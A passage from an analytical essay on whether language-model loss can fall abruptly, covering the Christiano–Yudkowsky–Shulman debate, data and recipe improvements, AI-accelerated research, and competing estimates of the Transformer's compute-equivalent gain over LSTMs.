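*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides a partial test. It covers programming competitions, four areas of science with heavy investment, and 2,067 contests on Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. The Kaggle contests drew almost 5.8 million submissions, about 2,800 per contest. Yin and Wang found punctuated progress in all of these settings. They explain it with a model in which occasional radical resets change what is achievable and small refinements then build on the new frontier. So thousands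 of attempts at the same problem do not remove the jumps. But Christiano's claim is that the jumps get smaller as a field grows, and a contest that starts from scratch is not much like language modelling after a decade of enormous spending.

### Discoveries already in the trend

Cotra pointed out that past software trends already include the Transformer. Extending them therefore assumes that similar discoveries will keep arriving at a similar rate. She asked Yudkowsky whether the same applies to human failings, since the trend also reflects the stupidity and neglect that slowed progress. If both are in the trend, neither is a reason to expect a break from it. A break would need something that the past did not contain, such as a discovery much larger than the Transformer.

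This is right about the average over a long period, but the Transformer's successor could still cause a visible jump in a single year. Software improved by an estimated 2.8x a year between 2012 and 2023. If one discovery during those eleven years was worth 10x, the average without it would have been about 2.3x. If the whole gain had come in one year, software would have improved by about 23x that year and 2.3x in each of the others.

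The table converts this into loss, assuming that compute also grows 5x a year and that the scaling exponent is 0.154.

| Year | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| Average year, as the trend would predict | 33% |
| Year without the discovery | 31% |
| Year in which the whole 10x arrives | 52% |
| Each year if the 10x arrives evenly over four years | 37% |

The trend would give a good ten-year forecast in all of these cases, but a bad forecast for next year if the discovery arrived all at once. Cotra's conclusion that a trend-breaking drop needs something bigger than the Transformer is therefore justified only if discoveries of the Transformer's size are frequent, or if they take several years to reach the best models. Gradual adoption is quite likely in practice, but it is a separate assumption that the Transformer's presence in the average does not support.

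Yudkowsky complained that people redraw trends once they know what happened, as in his example of clock speeds, and he worried about the same thing in AI. Some companies had announced models with enormous numbers of parameters that used only a small part of the network on each token, a design called mixture of experts. When such a model disappointed, people could say that computation mattered, not parameters. If it did something impressive, he expected many of the same people to celebrate the power of scale. He accepted that people can work out the right adjustment in advance, and that Shulman and Christiano were better at this than most of their readers.

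Shulman answered this particular case well by noting that the scaling-law experiments held the architecture fixed. They were the basis for predicting that GPT-3 would fall on the same line, but nobody had used them to predict the loss of a mixture-of-experts model trained with much less computation. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as noticeable evidence for Christiano's view. But he compared betting on trends to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, because although trends usually continue, the forecaster loses more than all the earlier winnings when one stops.

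Shulman's answer still leaves a gap in the argument about the Transformer, because a scaling law for one architecture doesn't predict when a better one will appear. The trend in overall software progress does include new architectures, but it is based on far fewer and rougher measurements. Christiano himself suggested that progress might always be "kind of lumpy", and that he and Yudkowsky might agree on the facts even though he calls it pretty smooth and Yudkowsky calls it pretty lumpy.

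### Bridges and the first aeroplane

Bensinger was not convinced by Shulman's reply about past technologies. He saw no reason why bridge sizes would increase more abruptly in a world where human-level science can be done by an algorithm that needs little compute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that if sudden impact is very rare in many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and one should expect it to apply to AI until some detail suggests otherwise. He used 5 per cent as an illustrative starting probability. Bensinger compared this to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it won't have the right book because most shops don't sell books.

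Ngo, an AI researcher who sympathised with Bensinger, thought Bensinger still gave too little weight to history. Even if old technologies share no mechanism with AI, they can show how rare great leaps of insight are and how often people exaggerate the difference between a new technology and the old one. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy did not see how he could give a sudden jump in AI more than a 5 per cent chance because it depends on unknown facts, yet refuse the same odds to countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries.

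The 5 per cent figure may be too low. A reader who went through the histories of 50 technologies judged that big discontinuities were far more common. Shah replied that about 24 per cent was reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but that the chance of one at a particular point is much lower. Spread over fifty years, 24 per cent comes to roughly half a per cent a year. The sample depended on one person's quick judgements, so it can't support a precise rate. Shah's distinction still matters for loss, because sharp drops could be common enough for one to have happened already and yet too rare to expect one soon.

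Most of this argument was about the impact of AGI, not about loss. For loss, Bensinger's bookshop example is actually a reason to take Shulman seriously, because Shulman's case doesn't depend on the comparison with bridges. People have measured language models for years, and those records, along with the rest of computer science, are much more relevant to the question. But they also include the Transformer, so they do not settle the question in Shulman's favour.

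Yudkowsky answered the whole approach with the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Flyer. He doubted that anyone studying trends in travel at the time could have predicted its first flight, even if people can fit it into a long history of travel afterwards. Christiano thought that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that this was closely connected with how few people had been working on it. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that the two sides disagree about how far AI has progressed. In his account, Christiano thinks that AlexNet was the equivalent of the first flight and that the field is now doing the long work of getting to airliners, while Yudkowsky thinks that large insights are still missing.

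The comparison with the Flyer suits abilities that a machine either has or lacks. Every language model has a loss, even a very bad model, so no value of loss corresponds to the first flight. A new method could still lower loss a great deal, but the Flyer gives no reason to expect that.

### A jump at the moment of AGI

Shulman expected progress to speed up enormously near AGI. In his default picture, AI systems help to improve AI software and hardware, the improved systems help even more, and spending may rise wildly at the end. He doubted that a secret algorithm would also cause an unprecedented jump in performance, without worse predecessors, just as this acceleration was beginning. He called that a "separate, additional miracle" and said it takes "a big probability penalty". As evidence, he noted that AI systems were already mastering a lot of mathematics and language with far less computing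 power than a human brain, and that they had passed human ability in one domain after another over decades.

He agreed that the field is disproportionately likely to cross a given milestone during an unusually favourable period, such as when neural networks moved onto graphics chips around the time of AlexNet. He still thought it mostly would not happen that way, and that an algorithmic change without precedent in computer science was unlikely to cause it.

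The penalty is large only if the jump and the arrival of AGI are independent. Suppose that a large enough jump happens in 2 per cent of years. If AGI arrives for unrelated reasons, there is a 2 per cent chance that both happen in the same year. But Yudkowsky thinks that AGI requires at least one more big insight. If he is right, the jump may bring about AGI, in which case their timing would not be a coincidence. So the "miracle" argument cannot show that AGI will come without a large discovery, because its premise is that AGI does not depend on one. The argument works better against someone who accepts that existing methods are enough for AGI but also predicts a dramatic discovery.

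In comments on the published conversations, Christiano gave a probability of 10 to 20 per cent to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines. The acceleration that he and Shulman both expected could by itself make loss fall very steeply, if AI systems found ten years' worth of ordinary improvements in one year.

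## The view that no single large discovery is needed

The two sides of the 2021 exchange argued about how large a discovery must be to make loss drop sharply. A third view is that no single large discovery is needed. Loss could also drop sharply if many modest improvements arrive close together, if developers find better training text, or if they suddenly use far more compute.

Under the scaling law, a 14x gain in effective compute lowers loss by the same amount whether it comes from a new architecture, ten small changes or 14 times as many chips.

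### Ten gains of 1.3x

Ten independent gains of 1.3x multiply to 13.8x. That is as large as many estimates of the Transformer's gain, and within the 10x to 100x range that Christiano read from the original paper. With a scaling exponent of 0.154, a gain of that size cuts reducible loss by a third. Real improvements often overlap, so the product is an upper estimate. If overlap reduced the average contribution to 1.2x, ten improvements would multiply to only about 6x.

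Whether ten such gains look sharp depends on how fast they come. The table assumes that compute grows 5x a year throughout.

| Time in which the ten gains arrive | Software gain per year | Yearly fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.3x | 25% |
| Three years | 2.4x | 32% |
| Two years | 3.7x | 36% |
| One year | 13.8x | 48% |

The three-year row roughly matches the actual pace of progress. Software progress of 2.1x to 2.8x a year is equivalent to three or four gains of 1.3x each per year. A sharp drop would require about three years of ordinary improvements in one year.

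Luck alone is unlikely to bring ten or more gains in the same year. If gains arrived independently at an average of 3.5 a year, that would happen about once in three centuries. This is Shulman's point about the law of large numbers again. The third view therefore depends on something making the gains arrive together.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives an idea of how a long run of separate improvements normally looks. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026) covers 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, more than three a month. Contestants publish each record immediately, so the gains appear one after another.

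A company can instead save up small improvements and apply them together. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, explains the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 this way. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, applied two years of "mundane" research at once and then used the compute it had accumulated.

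Over two years, software progress of 2.8x a year and compute growth of 5x a year multiply to 196x, enough to cut reducible loss by 56 per cent. A company that stalled for two years and then caught up could make that cut in a single step. But a company that had kept pace would have reached the same loss by the same date, so the drop may only return the stalled company to its old trend. The drop may also not appear in the best loss across the field, because competitors may have released better models during the stall.

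### Better training data

Better training data could produce a large gain without any change to the network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han (2026) compared public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select pages that improve a model's performance.

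They trained models on combinations of recipe and data with up to 10^19 operations, about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's training compute. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0 (1.51 per year), and six years of improvements in recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7 (1.24 per year).

However, the two gains do not multiply. Patel and Han estimate the joint improvement at 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give 44x. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. That result concerns scores at one compute budget, and it evidently does not mean that the compute savings multiply.

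Patel and Han judged the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, so none of these figures measures a gain in loss. They rejected loss on a fixed dataset because the models were trained on different text, and such a test favours models whose training text most resembles the dataset.

Suppose a test text spells a word "colour" nine times in ten and "color" otherwise, and the context doesn't indicate which spelling comes next. A model trained on equal numbers of the two spellings has an average loss of 0.69 at that word. A model trained on text with the same mix as the test has a loss of 0.33, which is the lowest possible. Extra compute would not help the first model, because its predictions already match the spelling frequencies in its training text. Matching the training data to the test can therefore remove loss that more compute would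 not, though the effect is smaller in practice because a large model can often predict the spelling from the rest of the page.

A developer that adds code to its training data should therefore expect lower loss on code, perhaps with no improvement on novels. The improvement on code would be real, but it would not show that the developer had found a method that learns better from any given text.

Benchmarks have some of the same problem. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes patents, scientific papers and program code, scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. They suggest that little of this specialised material helps with OLMES questions, which are in ordinary English. The choice of measure may also reverse a ranking. At the largest budget, the NeoX recipe scored lower than the GPT-2 recipe on OLMES but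 had a lower loss on educational web pages, though noise in the benchmark may explain this.

There are also good reasons to doubt that data matters as much at the scale of the leading models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can absorb it and benefit from the extra variety. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to reread many times. Patel and Han think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, and experiments with small runs cannot measure that benefit. Even *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reports signs that algorithms were beginning to matter more. These signs include larger changes to architecture at DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's parameters during training.

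Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which would support the third view. But it adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with scale, which would support the view that a few discoveries matter a great deal.

Patel and Han's evidence is stronger on how much better data contributes than on how suddenly that contribution could come. A gain of 1.51x a year is gradual. A sudden gain would need a new source of text or a way to generate good synthetic text, and they tested neither. Most of their collections are selected from the same stock of web pages, and the gains from selecting better within a fixed stock must eventually run out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would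 slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. However, the first shortage it discusses is of records of people doing their jobs, which matters more for automating work than for predicting text.

It is also unclear how Shulman would have counted a gain from data. He excluded inputs, and more text is an input, but a better filter for choosing text is a discovery. Even a modest discovery of this kind could have a large effect on one loss graph.

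### Faster research

The acceleration that Shulman expected from AI-assisted research does not need one big idea either. If researchers made discoveries three times as fast, software gains over a year would be 2.8³, or about 22x. With compute still growing 5x a year, reducible loss would fall by just over half. A year at the old pace plus a single 10x discovery would reduce it by about the same amount.

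AI systems already write code much faster than people do, but a researcher also has to test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, cites OpenAI's own figures that its researchers used about 900 per cent more tokens from AI coding tools than in July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If the number of experiments cannot grow much, research speeds up mainly through better choices of what to test.

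*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make those choices. Its eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, training language models and fine-tuning existing ones. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code and is the same in every run. Each attempt may use one H100 for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, and at least two attempted each task under the same conditions. The best human attempt on each task is the standard.

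Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This figure is the average ratio of the compute each used, measured where one matched the result the other had reached with its whole budget. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

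This 2.3x is a reduction in the resources needed to find improvements. It is not a compute-equivalent gain, which would reduce the compute needed to train a given model. Under two generous assumptions, that the whole advantage carried over to a leading company and that experiments were the only limit on research, software would improve by about 10.7x a year instead of 2.8x. Reducible loss would then fall by 46 per cent a year instead of 33, with a range of 35 to 61 per cent across the confidence interval.

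TasteVal's other measure supports this argument less. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they got there, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration, even though the models now reach expert-level results much sooner. These final results already include whatever the models achieved with the compute they saved. For a developer trying to reach a record low loss, the final result matters more than the speed.

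The experiments are also small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. *Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) describes a pattern in which AI agents beat people at low research budgets and fall behind at high ones. If this holds for pretraining research, the models' advantage would be smallest in the expensive experiments that leading companies need before they commit to a large run.

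TasteVal supports the idea that research can advance without large discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a structurally new component. The better solutions mostly combined or modified published techniques. None of the human experts' solutions contained a new component either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention. Still, Opus 5.5 beat the experts by doing the sort of work that, on this view, is enough for a sharp drop in loss.

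Much of the past improvement in data looks like work of this kind. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different text and comparing the results. Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task, which they did not use in the evaluation, that is almost exactly this. The goal is to choose the best 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The network and the training program are fixed, and the model is scored by its loss on held-out text.

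The supply of such improvements may be limited, and faster research would use it up sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it starts to require novel ideas. They also put their trend into an economic model of AI research and found that progress in algorithms could sustain itself if AI systems did all the research, but not if a third of the spending still went to human researchers and experiments took more than about 30 per cent. They call these calculations naive extrapolations.

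### What a sharp drop would be evidence of

If modest gains can arrive together, a sharp drop is much weaker evidence of a large discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a large discovery in a given year and that it would certainly cause a sharp drop. If other causes produce such a drop in 2 per cent of years, seeing one raises the probability of a discovery to about 72 per cent. If they produce one in 30 per cent of years, the probability rises only to about 15 per cent.

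Yudkowsky's sentence would then be true, because sharp drops would not need a discovery even as big as the Transformer. But they would not support his picture of a neglected insight that changes what AI can do. Shulman's sign would still be valid, since *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* records that Shulman asked for a local discovery as well as a kink, but it would be much harder to check.

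To tell whether a single discovery caused a sharp drop in loss, someone would have to train a model with the old method on the new model's compute and text, which would remove the effects of a larger run and better data. If the new model still had lower loss, they would need to take out its new techniques one at a time to see whether a single one accounted for most of the remaining difference. Few people outside the company that trained the new model could do this.

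## How large the Transformer's gain was

Outsiders can compare the Transformer with the LSTM because both designs are public and small versions take only hours to train. They can rarely make such a comparison for a company's newest model. Estimates of the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain still range from none to several hundred times. Researchers have compared it with different designs, using compute budgets that differed by many orders of magnitude, and some did not measure loss.

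### The translation results of 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation model and compared it with earlier translation systems on two standard tests, English to German and English to French. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Training compute is in units of 10^18 operations.

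| System | German score | German cost | French score | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 180 | 41.16 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 77 | 41.29 | 1,200 |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

GNMT was Google's LSTM translator, which already used attention. MoE added mixture-of-experts layers to the same kind of network. ConvS2S was a convolutional network, which has no running state. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

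Christiano read a gain of 10x to 100x from these results, about 100x for German and 10x for French. The German figure is too high, since the largest ratio of training compute for German is 55x, between the GNMT ensemble and the base Transformer. Yudkowsky suggested that someone check the claim, on the principle that surprising results in papers are often wrong. A reader of the published conversation checked it and got estimates from no gain to more than 300x, depending on the method.

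Most of the disagreement is about the ensembles. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) describes ensembles of eight ConvS2S models, which used eight times as much compute as one model, according to the table. They scored 1.2 points higher than a single model in German and 0.8 higher in French. The base Transformer used 23 times less compute than the German ensemble but only 2.9 times less than the single model. It also scored higher than both, so each ratio understates its advantage over that system. But nobody knows how well a single ConvS2S model would have scored if it had been trained with eight times as much compute. If one larger model would have beaten the ensemble, 23x overstates the Transformer's gain.

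The figures at the two ends of the reader's range are the least reliable. "No gain" comes from dividing each score by its compute, which makes the big Transformer look no better than MoE in German. The same measure makes the base Transformer look about six times better than the big one, because the first points take little compute. The reader got the figure of over 300x by estimating how fast scores rise with compute, comparing the two sizes of Transformer with single models and ensembles of the older designs. This gave about 5x for German and 100x to 300x for French. As the reader acknowledged, enlarging a model is not the same as adding copies of it.

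The estimates of training computation are also rough. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of chips and by a typical speed for each type of chip. If a recurrent network left its chips partly idle, this method would count operations that the chips never carried out. In that case, part of the Transformer's gain is in speed, which matters to anyone renting chips but does not show that the Transformer learns more from each operation. The big Transformer's French score is uncertain too, because the paper's table lists 41.8 but its text lists 41.0. The lower score would put it slightly below both ensembles.

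*The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes RNMT+, a recurrent translation network that adopted several newer techniques. It scored slightly higher on average than the big Transformer, with a similar number of parameters and fewer operations per pass through the network. That comparison doesn't cover the total computation used in training, and the base Transformer was still the fastest to train. But it suggests that some of the Transformer's lead in 2017 came from techniques that recurrent networks could also use.

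Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the gain at 20x to 50x. Both ends of that range come from the 2017 table, so it isn't independent evidence of a large gain. The lower end compares the base Transformer with the German ConvS2S ensemble, whose training compute they mislabel as French, and the upper end compares the big Transformer with the French ensemble. With single ConvS2S models in place of the ensembles, the range would be 2.9x to 6.5x. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a newsletter by a member of the same team, widens the range to 10x to 50x and describes it as the gain at large scale. But the largest training run in the table used only about 10^21 operations, and the team's own experiments tested smaller improvements, not the switch from LSTMs.

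### Comparisons on loss

Translation scores cannot show how far loss fell. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, compares the loss of LSTMs and Transformers with the same parameter count, training text and context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did but did worse on later ones, as expected given their fixed-size state. The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on the length of the test passages. Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against parameters, not compute, so this comparison does not give a compute-equivalent gain.

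Gwern relied on this comparison when arguing that LSTMs had stopped making good use of extra compute. Gwern also cited *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), in which Droppo and Elibol of Amazon Alexa fitted scaling laws to both designs. They trained models to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The LSTM's scaling exponent was 0.167 and the Transformer's was 0.197, and both designs approached the same irreducible loss. To halve the reducible loss, an LSTM needed 63.5 times as much compute and a Transformer 33.7 times as much. LSTMs were better at small sizes, so in this case the Transformer's gain started below 1x and grew.

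Gwern extrapolated these slopes over a 36,400-fold increase in compute, roughly the gap between the speech models and GPT-3, and got an advantage of about 6x. He considered this a lower bound because the speech models were already close to the irreducible loss and had little left to gain. That is a fair reason to distrust the estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Exponents for sound may not apply to text, and the speech models' loss was the average size of the errors in the predicted sound, which is a different quantity from a language model's loss.

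In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for about 230 language models, 103 of them Transformers, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its date. They then added a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was a reduction of only 4.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 7.0). They estimated that this reduction was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, or to nearly two years of progress in algorithms.

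A 4.6 per cent reduction in loss corresponds to that much compute because loss falls very slowly with compute in their formula. The two figures imply an exponent of about 0.024. This is far lower than the exponents for reducible loss, partly because their preferred version of the formula has no term for irreducible loss, so its exponent describes the whole loss.

The confidence interval for the gain is also wide, from 3.3x to 45.7x. Ho and colleagues could hardly have found a gain that grows with scale, since their method gives every Transformer the same percentage reduction. Their estimate rises from 6.6x at 10^22 operations to 7.2x at 10^25. They compared Transformers with all other architectures in their data, not only LSTMs, and did not control for context length. They also noted that the Transformer could be more important than 7.2x suggests if it made later increases in compute more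 productive.

Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless cite Ho and colleagues for a gain of 60x. The March 2024 text of Ho and colleagues' paper quotes a similar number from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model on English to French with 61 times less compute. The 60x may come from there, or from a revised estimate in the later conference version, which Gundlach and colleagues cite. The 61x covers three years of progress in translation, including the addition of attention to recurrent networks, so it doesn't measure what the Transformer alone added. The "nearly two years" of progress corresponds to the 7.2x figure.

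### Gundlach and colleagues' experiments

The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained LSTMs and Transformers in a study first published in November 2025 and later revised. The LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, and the Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million. All the models used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens.

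They made a real effort to give the LSTM a fair chance. They followed a strong recipe from 2017 and used a single layer. A second layer made the results worse at every size they tried. They departed from the recipe by turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In a test on a small LSTM, turning it off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. For each design, they also separately tuned the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is.

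They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9, subtracted it from every result and fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each level of compute, with these results for reducible loss:

- LSTM: 39.7·C^(−0.067)
- Early Transformer, with later refinements removed: 74.9·C^(−0.089)
- Modern Transformer: 86.2·C^(−0.093)

At a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a reducible loss of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Part of this gap comes from refinements made to the Transformer after 2017. At a reducible loss of 3.4, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, so the original design accounts for a factor of about 6.

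Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to larger budgets. At the compute typical of notable models in 2017, they put the gain at about 77x. At 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, they put the gain from the LSTM to an early Transformer at 352x. That early Transformer also follows the advice of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* on dividing compute between parameters and text, which gave models too little text. Switching to the division that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gave a further gain of 3.7x. Measured in logarithms, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the progress they could account for to replacing the LSTM.

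### Why the gain grows

The growth from 7.9x to hundreds follows from the difference in exponents. Suppose the LSTM's reducible loss is a·C^(−p) and the Transformer's is b·C^(−q), with q greater than p. If the LSTM uses compute C, the Transformer matches it with some smaller amount, T, for which

b·T^(−q) = a·C^(−p)

Solving for T gives T = (b/a)^(1/q)·C^(p/q). The gain is C divided by T:

gain = (a/b)^(1/q)·C^(1−p/q)

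Because q is greater than p, the gain keeps growing with C. It falls below 1x at small enough budgets, where the LSTM is the better choice.

For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the power of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.2796. The first factor, (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093), is about 0.00024. By the fitted curve, an LSTM reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 at about 8.4×10^17 operations. Raising that number to the power 0.2796 gives about 100,000, and multiplying by 0.00024 gives a gain of about 25x. Gundlach and colleagues report 29x, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the published exponents.

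According to the same curves, the two designs are equal at about 10^13 operations, far below the range of the experiments. Any language model people would want to use is well above that point.

The next table uses the fits for the LSTM and the early Transformer, with text and parameters well balanced for both models. It gives two gains for each budget because the gain depends on which model has that budget.

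| Compute (operations) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget | Cut in reducible loss at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7x | 14x | 16% |
| 10^19 | 40x | 130x | 28% |
| 10^22 | 220x | 1,300x | 38% |
| 10^25 | 1,200x | 12,000x | 47% |

The gains in the third column are larger because a Transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM with the same budget, and the LSTM's flatter loss curve means it needs much more compute to match that loss. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain at a given LSTM compute, but their 352x appears to use the Transformer's compute instead. At 1.3×10^22 operations, the rounded fits give about 230x if that is the LSTM's compute and 1,400x if it is the Transformer's. Dividing 1,400x by 3.7, to allow for the poor balance of parameters and text, gives about 380x, close to the published figure. The phrase "352x at 2023 compute"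 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which model used that compute.

In the table, the gain at the Transformer's budget rises about 900-fold from 10^16 to 10^25 operations, while the cut in reducible loss only triples. A gain of 1,000x rather than 100x would therefore save much more money on chips, but would make the drop on a loss graph only modestly larger.

### Whether an architecture can change the exponent

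All the large figures depend on the Transformer having a steeper curve than the LSTM, and there is evidence against this. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that changing the architecture moves the curve up or down but hardly changes its exponent. If that were true of the LSTM and the Transformer, the gain would be the same at every scale, and the 7.9x from small models would be a much better estimate of it than 352x.

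However, Hestness, Bansal and their colleagues mainly measured how performance improves with more training data. Gundlach and colleagues measured how loss falls with compute, which increases with both model size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues' compute exponent, αβ/(α+β), combines the benefit of more parameters (α) with that of more text (β). If the data fix β at 0.28 but a worse architecture lowers α from 0.34 to 0.20, the compute exponent falls from 0.154 to 0.117. An architecture that makes poor use of extra parameters, as Gwern complained LSTMs do, could therefore lower the compute exponent without changing the data exponent.

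Theories of scaling also tend to trace the exponent to the data. Bahri and colleagues relate it to the data's structure, including how many dimensions the data vary in. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, starting with the most useful. If the usefulness of these pieces follows a power law, so does the loss, whatever the network's internal structure.

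Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained Transformers to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps between connected points. They found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. They also trained Transformers on progressively simpler imitations of English, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. The scaling exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. The data therefore affect the exponent, though not necessarily through a power law in the data. Every network in these experiments was a Transformer, so the experiments don't show whether an LSTM would have had the same exponents.

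The two studies that fitted compute curves to both the LSTM and the Transformer, one on speech and one on text, found a steeper curve for the Transformer, but by different amounts. The gain grows 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute under Droppo and Elibol's exponents, and nearly doubles under Gundlach and colleagues'. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the exponent barely changed from the early to the modern Transformer, or from one optimiser to another. This supports the view that most changes to a network don't change the exponent, and suggests that replacing the LSTM was an exception.

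The results on later tokens suggest a plausible reason for the difference in exponents. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models' predictions improve faster over the course of a passage, so larger models benefit more from earlier text. If an LSTM's state drops part of that text, larger models are hurt more. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, and Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, which leave little earlier text for an LSTM to drop.

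Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which exponents could vary. The fixed-exponent version predicted held-out results slightly better, but the alternatives were nearly as good. The historical data are evidently too noisy to show whether the exponents vary.

### How far the small experiments reach

The exponents in Gundlach and colleagues' main comparison differ by only 0.026, and they extrapolate that difference from tiny models to budgets about 100,000 times larger. They tested what happens if the true difference is 25 per cent smaller or larger. If the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 operations, their estimate of 3,360x for all the progress since the LSTM ranges from 485x to 35,860x. If they hold the coefficient fixed instead, the range is 17x to 2.16 million. The second test is less informative because it also changes the losses at scales where they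 took measurements. The assumed irreducible loss matters much less than the exponents.

Even the 29x estimate seems to involve some extrapolation. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM would have used about 10^17 operations, by the usual rule that compute is six times parameters times tokens. The fitted curve reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at about eight times that much compute.

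The largest LSTM may also be a poor guide to one with billions of parameters, because so few of its parameters were in its recurrent part. Its vocabulary had 50,257 tokens and its layer was 384 units wide, so the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers took up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent part had only 1.2 million, whereas the largest Transformer had about 16 million parameters outside this table. In an LSTM with billions of parameters, most would be in the recurrent layers.

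Keeping a single layer becomes less reasonable as the network grows. In speech experiments, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did best with one layer for every 256 units of width. That ratio supports a single layer at the widths Gundlach and colleagues tested, but calls for four layers at a width of 1,024. A deeper LSTM might perform better at that size, in which case the extrapolation overstates the Transformer's gain.

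Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. They found little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers. They cite a cautionary example from training Transformers, where people long thought an older optimiser was much worse than a newer one until better settings removed most of the difference. Following the 2017 recipe, they also let the LSTM's training corrections reach back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128.

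Other choices favour the LSTM. Short sequences hide the Transformer's advantage on distant text. Gundlach and colleagues also counted operations, which leaves out the time chips sit idle when running an LSTM, so the gain measured in money would probably be larger. It isn't clear which set of biases is stronger. The results still support a gain of several times in small language models, and probably one that grows, but they don't justify treating 352x as a measurement.

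### What "the size of the Transformer" can mean

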